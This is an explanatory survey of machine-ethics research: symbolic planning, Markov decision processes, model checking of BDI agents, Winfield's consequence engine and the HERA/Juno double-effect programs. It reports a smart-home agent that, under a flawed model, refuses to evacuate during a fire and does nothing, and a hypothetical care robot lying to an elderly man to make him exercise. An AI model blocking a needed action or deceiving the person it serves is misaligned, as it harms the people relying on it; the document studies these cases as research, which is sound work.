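# Ethical decision making in planning and autonomous systems: what the term means in symbolic planning, verification and normative reasoning

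## How one term came to cover several kinds of research

In artificial intelligence, ethical decision making is the study of how a robot or other program can choose actions that respect moral rules or values while it carries out a task. Most researchers on the subject come from classical AI, which describes the world in explicit symbols or models and reasons over them, and they do not all use the term in the same way. In a footnote to *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023) note that researchers have used it for a variety of work, including symbolic planning and system verification, but they reserve it for "ethical concerns arising from sequential decision making systems".

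They needed the restriction because their paper compares two bodies of research. Work on algorithmic fairness mostly examines predictive systems that treat each case separately, such as a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. A sequential decision is one choice in a series, where earlier choices change what later ones can achieve. Their examples include driving a car and managing a power grid.

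Several papers use the term more broadly. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) sets out to verify the "ethical decision-making" of a component that filters a robot's possible next moves. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) offers a framework for "ethical decision making in the context of planning" and compares whole plans. In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025), an Ethical Decision Making model is a set of if-then rules that maps the facts of one case to a recommended action.

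The sequential sense has a separate history going back to at least 2016, when Abel, MacGlashan and Littman titled a workshop paper *Reinforcement Learning as a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make sequences of decisions, cites that paper. The planning sense is also still in use. In *Principles2Plan* (2025), Zhong, Song and Pagnucco describe a prototype in which a person and a large language model turn broad principles such as privacy into rules for a planning program.

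The distinction that Nashed and colleagues draw is hard to apply. Their abstract describes ethical decision making as work on "sequential decision making and planning", but their footnote puts symbolic planning among the other uses of the term, even though a symbolic plan is also a series of actions in which early steps make later ones possible. They note in another footnote that most of the literature that uses the words "sequential decision making" relies on one family of mathematical models, the Markov decision process and its variants. This likely explains the distinction, which may depend more on the choice of model than on whether the actions form a sequence. Checking this requires looking at what each system computes, and we need some vocabulary to describe that.

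### States, actions, plans and policies

The lecture notes *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) use the example of a person leaving home. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. In this example, it specifies whether the person is inside, whether the person has the keys, and whether the door is locked. These three yes-or-no facts give 2³ = 8 possible states.

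An *action* turns one state into another. Its *preconditions* are the facts that must hold before it can happen, and its *effects* are the facts it changes. For example, a person can unlock a door only if it is locked and they have the keys, and the effect is that the door is open. A *plan* is a fixed sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. If the person starts inside, behind the locked door and without the keys, and the goal is to be outside with the keys, the plan is to get the keys, unlock the door and leave. Unlocking the door cannot come first because the person doesn't have the keys until they pick them up.

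In the formal version, a planning problem has a set of facts $F$, a set of operators $O$, a starting state $I$ and a goal $G$. Each operator $o$ carries a list of preconditions, a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete. It applies in state $s$ when $pre(o) \subseteq s$, and it produces the new state

$$s' = (s \cup add(o)) \setminus del(o).$$

A sequence of operators is a plan if each one is applicable in the state where it is used and the final state contains $G$. The number of possible actions grows quickly with the size of the problem. With 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, Aiello and Georgievski count 45 million possible instances of the single action "load". That is too many to label morally by hand, so designers have to state ethical rules in general terms and let a program apply them.

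Classical planning, the oldest form, assumes that actions always have their stated effects, that nothing changes except through the agent's actions, and that a plan either meets the goal or fails. (An *agent* is any program or robot that takes actions.) An all-or-nothing goal can't capture ethical differences between plans that meet it. Suppose one plan gets the person out of the house with the keys, and another does the same after taking them from a neighbour's pocket. Both meet the goal, so to tell them apart the designer must add an *ethical principle*, a formal rule that sorts acts, plans or policies into permissible and impermissible ones, or ranks them. "Morally permissible" then means permissible under the principle in use, and the same plan may be impermissible under another.

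A *policy* assigns an action to every state the agent may reach. In the house example, a policy could have the agent pick up the keys if it doesn't have them, unlock the door if it has the keys and the door is locked, and leave if it has the keys and the door is open. If the lock jams, an agent following this policy tries again, because it is still in a state whose action is "unlock", while an agent following the plan moves on to "leave" even though the door is still locked.

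### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated choice under uncertainty, and solving one yields a policy. Nashed and colleagues define it by four components, $\langle S, A, T, R \rangle$. $S$ is a finite set of states and $A$ a finite set of actions. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for taking $a$ in $s$, a number that represents how good or bad the designer considers it. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action $\pi(s)$ to every state, and its value is

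$$V^{\pi}(s) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^{\pi}(s'), \quad \text{where } a = \pi(s).$$

$V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The first term on the right is the reward for the present step. The sum runs over every state that might come next and weights the value of each by its probability. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count relative to present ones.

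To apply the equation to the locked door, suppose that leaving with the keys gives a reward of 10 and ends the task, every other action gives a reward of −1, the lock opens four times in five, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. With the keys in hand and the door open, the value is 10. With the keys in hand and the door locked, it is the solution of $V = -1 + 0.9\,(0.8 \times 10 + 0.2\,V)$, about 7.56. Before the person has the keys, it is $-1 + 0.9 \times 7.56$, about 5.80. Picking up the keys gives an immediate reward of −1, so the benefit of doing it comes entirely from the steps it makes possible. A myopic agent, one that compares only immediate rewards, would stay in the hall forever if standing still gave a reward of 0.

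An optimal policy picks, in every state, an action that maximises the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^{*}(s')\right].$$

The name "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. If the agent has made a promise or injured someone, that fact can therefore affect a later choice only if the designer has made it part of the state.

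Nashed and colleagues report that adjusting rewards is the most popular way to change the behaviour of a reward-maximising agent, but they consider it the least effective. A reward function converts every outcome into the same unit, so enough future reward will outweigh any penalty, whatever the penalty stands for. They favour constraining the policy directly, for instance by limiting how often the agent may take a certain action in a certain state.

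That preference fits their account of this literature, in which a system is ethical if its behaviour conforms to a set of rules for acting, either learned or prescribed. They trace part of this outlook to early military prototypes, whose potential use of lethal force made the existing rules for the conduct of war relevant. Their own example is a power plant that must balance cost against outages and has to cut off a neighbourhood when demand exceeds supply. The MDP gives a method for choosing once the designer has specified states and rewards, but somebody has to answer the moral question of which neighbourhood ought to lose power as part of that specification.

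### Norms, verification and agent programs

A *norm* is an obligation, prohibition or permission that applies to an agent under stated conditions. Unlike a precondition, a norm is something the agent can break. A person needs keys to unlock a door, but someone who has promised to lock up can still leave the door open. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) models this in a simulated rescue task, where the rescue vehicle can drive through hazardous squares, but each entry takes extra time and counts as a violation. Some norms, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, take effect only after a breach, such as a duty to apologise for a broken promise.

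*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a stated property. One approach is to describe the system in logic and deduce the property from the description. Another is *model checking*, in which a program explores every possible execution of a finite model and looks for one that violates the property. In the house example, which is small enough to check by hand, one property might be "the person is never outside without the keys". If the person can put the keys down as well as pick them up, the property fails, and the checker would return a sequence that violates it: get the keys, unlock, put the keys down, leave. Ordinary testing might never cover that sequence.

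A proof about a model holds for the real system only as far as the model is accurate. Dennis and colleagues therefore use a variant of model checking that checks the program itself. Their tool builds on Java Pathfinder, which runs a Java program on a modified virtual machine and explores all its execution paths. The program's surroundings still have to be simulated in finite form, so the proof doesn't cover the physical world.

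Verifiers also have to decide which property to prove. Ideally they would prove that the system always does the right thing, but many dilemmas have no agreed answer, as Dennis and Fisher (2024) point out in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. They identify two sorts of property that can be checked. The first concerns implementation, and requires that the program always pick the least unethical option available according to its ethical theory. A program can pass this check while applying a bad theory. The second concerns the rules themselves. The verifier takes a scenario where people agree on the right action and checks that the program chooses it.

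Dyoub and Lisi, by contrast, verify a set of fuzzy rules, in which a condition such as "the risk is high" can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Their model handles one case at a time. Some rules estimate an ethical risk level from the facts of the case, and others use that level to recommend an action. They translate the rules into a Petri net, a graph that shows which conditions trigger which conclusions, and search it for four structural defects: gaps, contradictions, circular chains and redundant rules. A contradiction arises, for example, when two rules together lead from certain facts to a conclusion and a third rule leads from the same facts to its negation.

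Several of the verified systems are *BDI agents*, programs organised around data structures called beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are stored facts about the surroundings, desires are goals, and intentions are the courses of action the program has adopted. Such an agent usually selects a plan from a library written by a programmer, whereas a classical planner constructs one. The design suits verification because the model checker can inspect the beliefs and intentions directly. It can therefore check properties that refer to why the program acted, for example that it never selects an action while it has a stored belief that a safer one is available.

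### The moral theories behind the rules

Most of the ethical principles in this research come from a handful of moral theories, which *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) summarises. *Utilitarianism* holds that the right action is the one that produces the greatest net well-being for everyone it affects. *Deontology* judges an action by whether it conforms to moral rules or duties. The philosopher W. D. Ross proposed *prima facie duties*, such as fidelity, justice and beneficence, which carry moral weight but can give way to one another when circumstances demand it. *Virtue ethics* focuses on character and judges an action by whether a person with virtues such as courage or justice would do it. Programmers also borrow narrower doctrines, such as the principle of double effect, which can permit harm as a side effect but not as a means.

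Programs based on the same ethical theory can evaluate different things. A utilitarian program can add up the consequences of one move or of a hundred, and a prohibition on lying can rule out a single lie or every plan that contains one. Two systems labelled "utilitarian" may therefore have little in common as decision procedures.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor distinguishes four kinds of agent in a widely used classification, which he restated in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007). An *ethical-impact agent* is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design. A cash machine, for example, is programmed to pay out the correct amount but contains no representation of honesty.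 An *explicit ethical agent* has general principles and works out what they require in a given situation. Moor's example in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* is Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act. *Full ethical agents*, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

The systems examined here are mostly explicit agents in this sense. The practical motive for building them, according to Dennis and Fisher, is that designers find it harder to foresee every situation and settle the ethics in advance as machines move into more changeable surroundings. In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein describe a taxonomy of explicit ethical agents for systems that plan under moral constraints.

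The label can hide differences in when systems apply a moral principle, though. A planner may apply one while computing a policy, then output a plain table of states and actions. The machine that follows the table does no moral reasoning during operation, so at that stage it resembles the cash machine. Moor allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. For comparing systems, it is more useful to know when the principle is applied than which kind of agent the system is.

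### Three questions for every system

Methods differ in whether they evaluate a single act, a whole plan, a policy or the program itself. In the house example, "do not take someone else's keys" can apply to one act, while "leave nobody locked inside at the end" applies to a plan. A limit on the probability of locking somebody in applies to a policy, since a policy covers all the ways events might unfold. A proof that the control software always obeys such a rule applies to the program.

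Ethical evaluation can happen at different times. Verification usually takes place at design time, before anyone uses the system. A planner can evaluate a plan or policy after receiving the task but before the first action. Other systems compare the available actions at each step. Later evaluation can use newer information but leaves less time for computation and human review.

The ethics is sequential to the extent that the verdict on one step can depend on later or earlier steps. A system can produce a long series of actions and still judge each one in isolation. If the verdict can depend on later steps, an action that is harmless in itself can be wrong because of what it leads to or prevents. If it can depend on earlier steps, whether an action is permissible can change with what the agent has already done or committed to doing.

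The rescue simulation by Muñoz-Avila and colleagues shows how much this last point matters. A vehicle moves across a grid where several victims wait, each with a deadline. It can carry two people at a time and completes a rescue by delivering the victim to a safe haven. In the paper's example, a user assigns the vehicle to rescue John, while Sheila and Max also need help. Every version of the agent uses the same planner, which breaks large tasks into smaller ones until it reaches individual actions. The versions differ in how they may alter the task list along the way.

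The utilitarian version considers a detour to a nearby victim by comparing the current state with the state just after the pickup. Its score is

$$U = 100 \times \text{rescued} + 50 \times \text{carrying} - 100 \times \text{dead} - \text{hazard exposure} - \text{time}.$$

Picking up Sheila adds 50 points for a passenger, which can easily exceed the points lost on the trip. The vehicle makes the detour and misses John's deadline. If the deadline passes only after the pickup, the comparison leaves out the 100-point loss for his death. A deontic version ignores Sheila and checks, one action at a time, whether a different move would avoid a hazardous square. It reaches John by a longer but safe route. An agent that combines the two mechanisms avoids the hazards but goes to Sheila and arrives too late to save John.

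In the combined case, the "dutiful" version rescues John because it has an additional check, which accepts a detour only if it leaves enough time for the assigned rescue. It rejects the detour to Sheila, collects John by the safe route, and then picks up Max, since the commitment to John no longer prevents this. In experiments, this version kept a high rate of success on the assigned task while still making additional rescues and observing the norm. Like the other versions, it evaluates moves during execution and uses the same utilities and prohibition, but its choice of the next move also depends on whether later steps can still fulfil an earlier commitment.

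## A robot that steps between a person and a hole

In the simplest of these systems, ethical decision making means filtering a robot's possible next actions. An ordinary control program has several moves available, and a separate component removes the ones that would be worse for people. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) call their version of this component a *consequence engine* in *Towards an Ethical Robot*. Its core is a simulator with models of the robot, its surroundings and anyone moving nearby. The engine runs alongside the robot's controller, which also works without it.

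In the example, a person is walking straight towards a hole in the ground, and a nearby robot can choose from four actions. The engine simulates each action and scores the outcome separately for the robot and the person: 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, person falls |
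| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot and person collide before the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, person falls |

The engine then applies an if-then rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, it outputs the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it outputs whichever action is least unsafe for the person. Here the person's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the engine selects "ahead right", the action that scores 4. The robot drives into a collision it would normally avoid, because a collision harms the person less than a fall.

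If the person were walking somewhere else, all four of the person's scores would be 0, and the rule would exclude only the action that takes the robot into the hole. If the person will fall whatever the robot does, the scores are all 10, which also counts as "equally safe", so the rule again excludes only that action and the robot protects itself.

Winfield and colleagues point out that the rule resembles the first of Asimov's three laws, which forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. They don't suggest that an ethicist would accept the robot as ethical for that reason.

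### Experiments with e-puck robots

They tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. One e-puck had the engine, and others stood in for people. The "hole" was a virtual square, 60 cm across, in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. The stand-ins drove straight ahead and could avoid obstacles with infrared sensors, but they couldn't detect the hole. The robot with the engine could therefore save a stand-in by driving close to it, which triggered the stand-in's obstacle avoidance and turned it away from the hole.

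Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible destinations for the robot, looking ten seconds ahead for each. It could simulate these roughly 300 seconds in half a second because the simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time on a nearby laptop.

With no one else in the arena, the robot avoided the hole on every run. With one "human", it diverted the human every time and then went on to its goal. In the third trial, two humans started at equal distances from the hole. Over 33 runs, the robot saved one human in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14, according to a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014).

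The 14 failures are surprising because the robot had time to save one human. Winfield watched the videos and explains the failures by saying that the robot "dithers". It sets off towards one human, turns almost immediately towards the other, and reaches neither in time. In a later talk, *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) attributes this to the engine's timing, which lets the robot change its decision every half second.

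The engine keeps no memory from one run to the next. This helps with prediction because the simulator assumes that a human will continue in a straight line at the same speed, and restarting every half second corrects the resulting errors as the robot gets closer. But it also means that nothing keeps the robot to a rescue it has begun. The successful trials depended on chance differences in starting position and timing, which led the engine to detect one human's danger before the other's.

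Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a rule for deciding between the two humans because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. However, a rule that didn't judge which human mattered more might have prevented much of the dithering. For example, the robot could have finished the rescue already under way, or tossed a coin once and kept to the result.

### A version for the model checker

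Experiments test only the runs someone carries out. Dennis and colleagues wanted a proof covering every run, so they rebuilt the engine in Java for *Agent Java Pathfinder* (AJPF), their model checker for BDI agents. The properties it checks can include time operators such as "always" and "eventually".

The rebuilt engine replaces the if-then rule with a filter that considers one type of actor at a time, in a fixed order of priority. For an actor type $h$ and a set of available actions $A$, it keeps

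$$f(h, A) = \{\,a \in A : c_h(a) \leq c_h(a') \text{ for every } a' \in A\,\},$$

where $c_h(a)$ is the total severity of the predicted outcomes of action $a$ for actors of type $h$. The engine applies this to the first type on the list, then filters the surviving actions again for the next type. If several actions remain at the end, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal.

If the priority list puts humans first, the filter reduces the four actions in the table to "ahead right". If it puts the robot first, the filter keeps "ahead left" and "stand still". The human's scores for these two are equal, so the second round keeps both, and the human falls. The program is otherwise identical, so its ethics comes entirely from the priority list and the severity scores, which the programmer supplies.

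A strict order can also lead to a different choice than adding up everyone's scores. Suppose the robot could stop the human only by falling into the hole itself, with scores of 10 for the robot and 4 for the human. The total would be 14, against 10 for standing still, so under a simple sum the robot would stand still. Under the filter, it would rescue the human because the filter compares the outcomes for the human first. The e-puck program used a weighted sum, but Dennis and colleagues note that its weights were large enough to reproduce the effect of a strict order.

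### What the model checker proved

Dennis and colleagues replaced the arena with a 5 by 5 grid to keep the model finite. The hole was in the centre, and the robot and two humans started in a column along one side. At each step, the robot could move in a straight line to any square, while each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It couldn't prove that no human ever falls, because humans sometimes do fall in this model. In several situations, the hole lies between the robot and a human who is about to fall, so the robot can't reach the human in a single straight move without falling in first.

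Dennis and colleagues then tested a weaker property, that a human in danger doesn't fall if the robot has a safe path to them. They had the simulated environment signal both the danger and the safe path, and AJPF proved the property for both humans. This was unexpected because, if both humans moved towards the hole at once, the robot should have had to leave one of them at risk despite having a safe path to each.

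The weaker property held in these cases because of the robot's first move. The robot could not detect any danger until the humans had moved at least once, and by then it had already gone to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal. When both humans were in danger, the hole always blocked its way from there, leaving no safe path to the second human.

They also exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. The first human never falls, and the second falls with a probability of 0.71875. These results are of little use for predicting how the e-pucks behave, because the robot in the grid can cross the whole arena in one step and the humans move at random, whereas the e-puck humans drove steadily towards the hole.

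Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine in isolation to get a result that didn't depend on the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four predicted outcomes: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision and robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four together. They used AJPF to check every combination and proved that the engine selects an action predicted to put the human in the hole only if every other action is too.

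Another theorem from this check shows a weakness in the ordering. The engine selects an action that puts the robot in the hole only if each alternative puts the robot or the human in the hole, or involves the human in a collision. It would therefore destroy the robot to spare a person a low-speed collision. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language can't express exceptions for such cases, and that an outcome counts as equally bad in every context.

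### Ordering tasks by Asimov's laws

AJPF checked a different program from the Python one that had controlled the e-pucks. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) narrowed this gap in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They wrote the ethical rules in a Python library for BDI agents and built a translator that automatically turns those rules into a model for AJPF.

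The 2014 engine could test a grid of destinations only because the arena was so simple. In the new design, the robot's controller proposes a few tasks, such as walking to object A or object B, and the engine simulates those. If all of them leave a human too close to danger, a planner adds three more tasks, which send the robot to points on the human's predicted path, beginning with the earliest one it can reach in time.

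The robot compares tasks in the order of Asimov's three laws, first by how close each task leaves the human to danger, then by how well it carries out an order from the human, and then by how close the robot itself comes to danger. Further rules break ties by the robot's waiting time or walking distance. Each comparison has a threshold, so if two tasks both keep the human far enough from danger, the robot treats them as equal on that point and moves to the next law. The thresholds are ethical settings too, since Bremner and colleagues note that a high one for danger to the robot makes it more inclined to protect itself.

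The test used two NAO robots, small humanoids, with one standing in for a human. Object A was "dangerous" and B was safe. When the human stood still, the robot went to B even though its own goal was to walk to A, but it walked to A when the human ordered it to. When the human headed for A, the robot compared five candidates: the two objects and three interception points. Two of the points kept the human far enough from A, and the robot chose the one that was safer for itself. In another run, the robot stopped carrying out an order so that it could rescue the human, then finished the order.

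For the proof, AJPF gave the decision module every combination of comparison results. Under a given law, one task could be better than another, worse, or neither. With two tasks, the model had 1,192 states, and each check took less than a minute. AJPF proved, for example, that if the robot chooses the task more dangerous to itself, the other task must be worse under the first or second law.

Bremner and colleagues stopped the three-task check after a week. Their setup allowed impossible combinations, such as task 1 beating task 2, task 2 beating task 3, and task 3 beating task 1. No task is best in such a cycle, so the program selects none. After they ruled out these combinations, the model had about 1.7 million states, and checking each of the three laws took between 64 and 76 hours. They consider three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three, but the module compared five in the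 rescue experiment.

Checking a program directly is slow. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) cites a property that took 65 seconds to check in another tool, SPIN, and nine hours in AJPF. But AJPF usually checks the code that the agent will run, and *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that it does so offline, so the robot is no slower. Bremner and colleagues' robot, however, ran Python, and AJPF checked a translation of it, so the slow check did not verify the program the robot ran.

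The proof also concerns only the implementation. As Dennis and Fisher note, it doesn't show that the laws match the values of the people affected.

### One move at a time

The 2014 engine simulates ten seconds ahead, so its evaluation of an action depends on later events but not on the robot's later choices. Dennis and colleagues note that because the simulation covers a single robot action, the engine can't detect that an action leads to a situation where only unethical actions remain.

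In their own grid, for example, nobody is in danger when the robot moves to the far corner, so the filter allows the move. But the move puts the hole between the robot and the second human, who then falls about 72% of the time. The engine doesn't account for this risk because it evaluates each of the robot's decisions as if no others would follow. A program that also simulated the robot's next move could have counted the risk against the corner.

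The version by Bremner and colleagues comes closer to planning. To intercept the human, the robot walks to a point and waits for them to arrive, so one "task" contains several steps. The robot also stores an order as a belief, so an earlier event can affect a later choice. But it compares single destinations about once a second, without checking which tasks will be available after the one it chooses.

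Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, make a similar criticism. They describe consequence engines as judging individual actions or short-horizon plans, and they propose judging whole trajectories. Their filter takes the action $u_0$ that a controller suggests and replaces it with the action $u$ that minimises

$$\lVert u - u_0 \rVert^2 + \eta\,\Psi(x, u),$$

where $\Psi$ is a weighted sum of norm violations in state $x$ and $\eta$ sets how strongly the filter corrects them. The first term keeps the correction small. In this basic form, the filter also considers only the current step. It becomes sequential in an extended form, which adds up expected rewards minus violations over a number of future steps. That brings back the problem that Nashed and colleagues raised about reward functions, since enough reward can outweigh a violation.

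*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) keeps the separate supervising layer but drops the simulation. It adds a BDI agent, verified with AJPF, to a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. The agent stops the robot if it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. The paper presents this as a safety function and doesn't mention ethics, although the 2014 robot was also mostly concerned with preventing collisions and falls.

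In *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026) replace the simulator with a language model that reads a description of a robot arm's next task. They trained the model on short texts labelled morally acceptable or unacceptable. If its risk score for the task is too high, the arm moves to a safe position instead. The model classified about 73% of held-out texts correctly, but it classified 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones as acceptable. Because its only input is the description, it gives "hand over the knife" the same score whoever is standing there and whatever the arm has just done.

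Winfield said in his 2025 talk that no ethical robots were yet in real-world use. He had also come to doubt that anyone should build them. In the Robohub article *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, he argues that the risk of unscrupulous people tampering with a robot's ethical rules raises serious doubts about putting such rules into safety-critical machines like driverless cars.

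## A smart home that refused to evacuate during a fire

Winfield's consequence engine compares how bad each action's predicted outcomes are without accounting for how the harm comes about. The *principle of double effect* does account for this, since it can permit harm as a side effect but not as a means to a good end.

*The Principle of Double Effect Applied to Ethical Dilemmas* (Bentzen, 2016) formalizes the principle in logic and applies it to a dilemma that Winfield and colleagues had studied with robots. Two programs build on this work. *HERA* (hybrid ethical reasoning agents) is a software library that evaluates actions under several moral theories. *Juno* reimplements HERA within a BDI agent so that researchers can check it with AJPF. In both programs, an ethical decision is an evaluation of a single act, based on a model of what the act would cause.

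### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the principle to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that killing an attacker in self-defence can be lawful if the defender doesn't intend the death. In a standard modern example, one bomber pilot kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while another attacks a military target and foresees that the same number of civilians will die. The principle forbids the first pilot's act but may permit the second's if the good achieved is proportionate to the harm.

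A program needs a more exact description of the situation. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) uses a *causal agency model*, which lists the available actions, their possible consequences and the consequences the agent intends. Each action and consequence has a utility, a number for how good or bad it is. Each consequence also has a mechanism, a formula that is true exactly when the consequence occurs.

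The program decides what caused what with a *but-for test*. In a model $M$ where the agent takes option $w$, $x$ is a but-for cause of $y$, written $x \leadsto y$, if

$$M, w \models x \wedge y \quad \text{and} \quad M_{\neg x}, w \models \neg y.$$

The first part requires that $x$ and $y$ both occur. For the second part, the program sets $x$ to false, ignores the mechanism that would normally produce it, and recalculates everything that depends on it. If $y$ no longer occurs, $x$ was necessary for $y$.

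An action $a$ is permissible if it meets five conditions:

1. The action itself is good or neutral: $u(a) \geq 0$.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence: $u(c) \geq 0$ for every intended consequence $c$.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence: $u(c) > 0$ for some intended $c$.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one: there are no $x$ and $y$ such that $x \leadsto y$, $u(x) < 0$ and $u(y) > 0$.
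5. The consequences are good on balance: their utilities add up to more than 0.

Lindner and colleagues illustrate the fourth condition with a care robot that has to get an elderly man, Mr Smith, to exercise. The robot tells him, falsely, that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails. He believes this, so he exercises and becomes healthy. His false belief has a utility of −1 and his health +5, so the total is positive and a utilitarian program permits the lie. But if the program removes the false belief from its model, the exercise and the health disappear too. The false belief is therefore a means to his health, and the principle of double effect forbids the lie.

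Under the but-for test, HERA can also permit what looks like harming one person as a means of saving others. In another example, an overloaded boat will sink with everyone aboard unless the crew throws the heaviest person into the sea. HERA permits this because the heaviest person would have drowned anyway, so being thrown overboard doesn't count as a but-for cause of the death.

### The fire at night

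Dennis and Fisher describe what happened when Juno applied the principle in a smart home. The house can turn on the lights and attempt an evacuation. A fire has started, and there is no daylight. The model has four mechanisms, in which ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{lights on} &:= \text{turn lights on} \\
\text{people can see} &:= \text{lights on} \vee \text{daylight} \\
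\text{people leave} &:= \text{evacuation attempt} \wedge \text{people can see} \\
\text{people are safe} &:= \text{people leave} \vee \neg\,\text{danger in house}
\end{aligned}
$$

Having the lights on has a utility of −1, because it consumes resources, and people being safe has a utility of +10. The model assigns no other utilities. Juno considers four options, one of which is doing both things.

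| Option | Lights on | People safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn on the lights | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Attempt an evacuation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do both | −1 | +10 | 9 |

Only the last option gets anyone out, and its total of 9 satisfies the fifth condition. To check the fourth condition, the program sets "lights on" to false. Nobody can then see, so nobody leaves and nobody is safe. This makes the lights a but-for cause of people's safety. Because they also have a negative utility, they count as a bad means to a good end, so the principle forbids the evacuation.

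The other three options fail the fifth condition because none has a positive total. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Juno, specifies that the agent does nothing when it finds no permissible action.

Dennis and Fisher had wanted the house to turn on the lights and evacuate. They explain that they did not fully understand the principle's conditions when they built the model.

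The model they print would fail two more conditions. The intended consequences of turning on the lights include "lights on", which has a utility of −1, so the second condition fails. The evacuation's only intended consequence is that people leave, which has no utility of its own, so the third condition fails. Both failures are easy to correct by listing safety as the intended consequence, much as Lindner and colleagues list only Mr Smith's health, but the fourth condition would still forbid the evacuation.

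### Repairing the model or the principle

Dennis, Fisher and their co-authors on the Juno paper couldn't agree on how to resolve the example. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating resource consumption as a separate consequence of the lights being on. "Lights on" would then have a utility of 0, and "resources consumed" would have −1. If the program sets "resources consumed" to false, the lights are still on and people still get out. Resource consumption is therefore a side effect, the total is still 9, and the principle permits the evacuation. One of the smart-home models in the Juno paper already attaches the −1 to electricity in this way.

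This repairs the model without changing the principle. The lamps use the same electricity in both versions, but the verdict depends on which variable is assigned the negative value. A modeller could make the lie to Mr Smith permissible in the same way, by moving the −1 from his false belief to a later effect that plays no part in getting him to exercise, such as an injury to his dignity.

One reason to treat the two cases differently is that lamps using no power would light the way out just as well, whereas the robot's trick works only because it deceives Mr Smith. The five conditions don't include this reasoning, so the modeller has to supply it. Philosophers call a related difficulty the *problem of closeness*. Some harms are so close to the agent's means that it is hard to say whether they are part of the means or a side effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no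 clear resolution has emerged.

The repair also fails on a slightly different model. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023), a set of slides for a talk, people leaving the house also has a utility of −1. They must leave to be safe, so moving the negative utility of the lights makes no difference. The agents in the Juno paper can instead handle this by changing utilities to suit the context. In the paper's case study, leaving the house normally has a small negative utility, which rises to 0 when there is a fire.

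An alternative is to change the principle. Philosophers usually apply double effect to grave harms such as death, and the *Stanford Encyclopedia* points out that surgeons amputate limbs to save lives without doing wrong. The formal version has no such limit, so it forbids using a harm with a utility of −1 as a means, just as it would one with a utility of −1,000. If the fourth condition ignored small harms, the house would evacuate without any change to the model. However, Mr Smith's false belief also has a utility of −1, so the new principle would also permit the lie unless the modeller gave deception a more negative utility.

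### What verification can establish

Dennis and Fisher propose verifying two kinds of property, which give opposite results for the smart home. The program would pass a check that it applies its theory correctly, because the refusal to evacuate follows from the five conditions and the utilities. But it fails a test scenario that requires the house to evacuate whenever there is a fire, day or night.

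Engineers make a similar distinction between verification, checking that they built the system correctly, and validation, checking that they built the correct system. Model checking can help with both. Dennis and Fisher also used it on test scenarios for an unmanned aircraft, to check that the aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available.

For the smart home, the Juno paper states the required behaviour as

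$$\Box\,(B(\text{fire}) \Rightarrow \Diamond\, D(\text{evacuate})).$$

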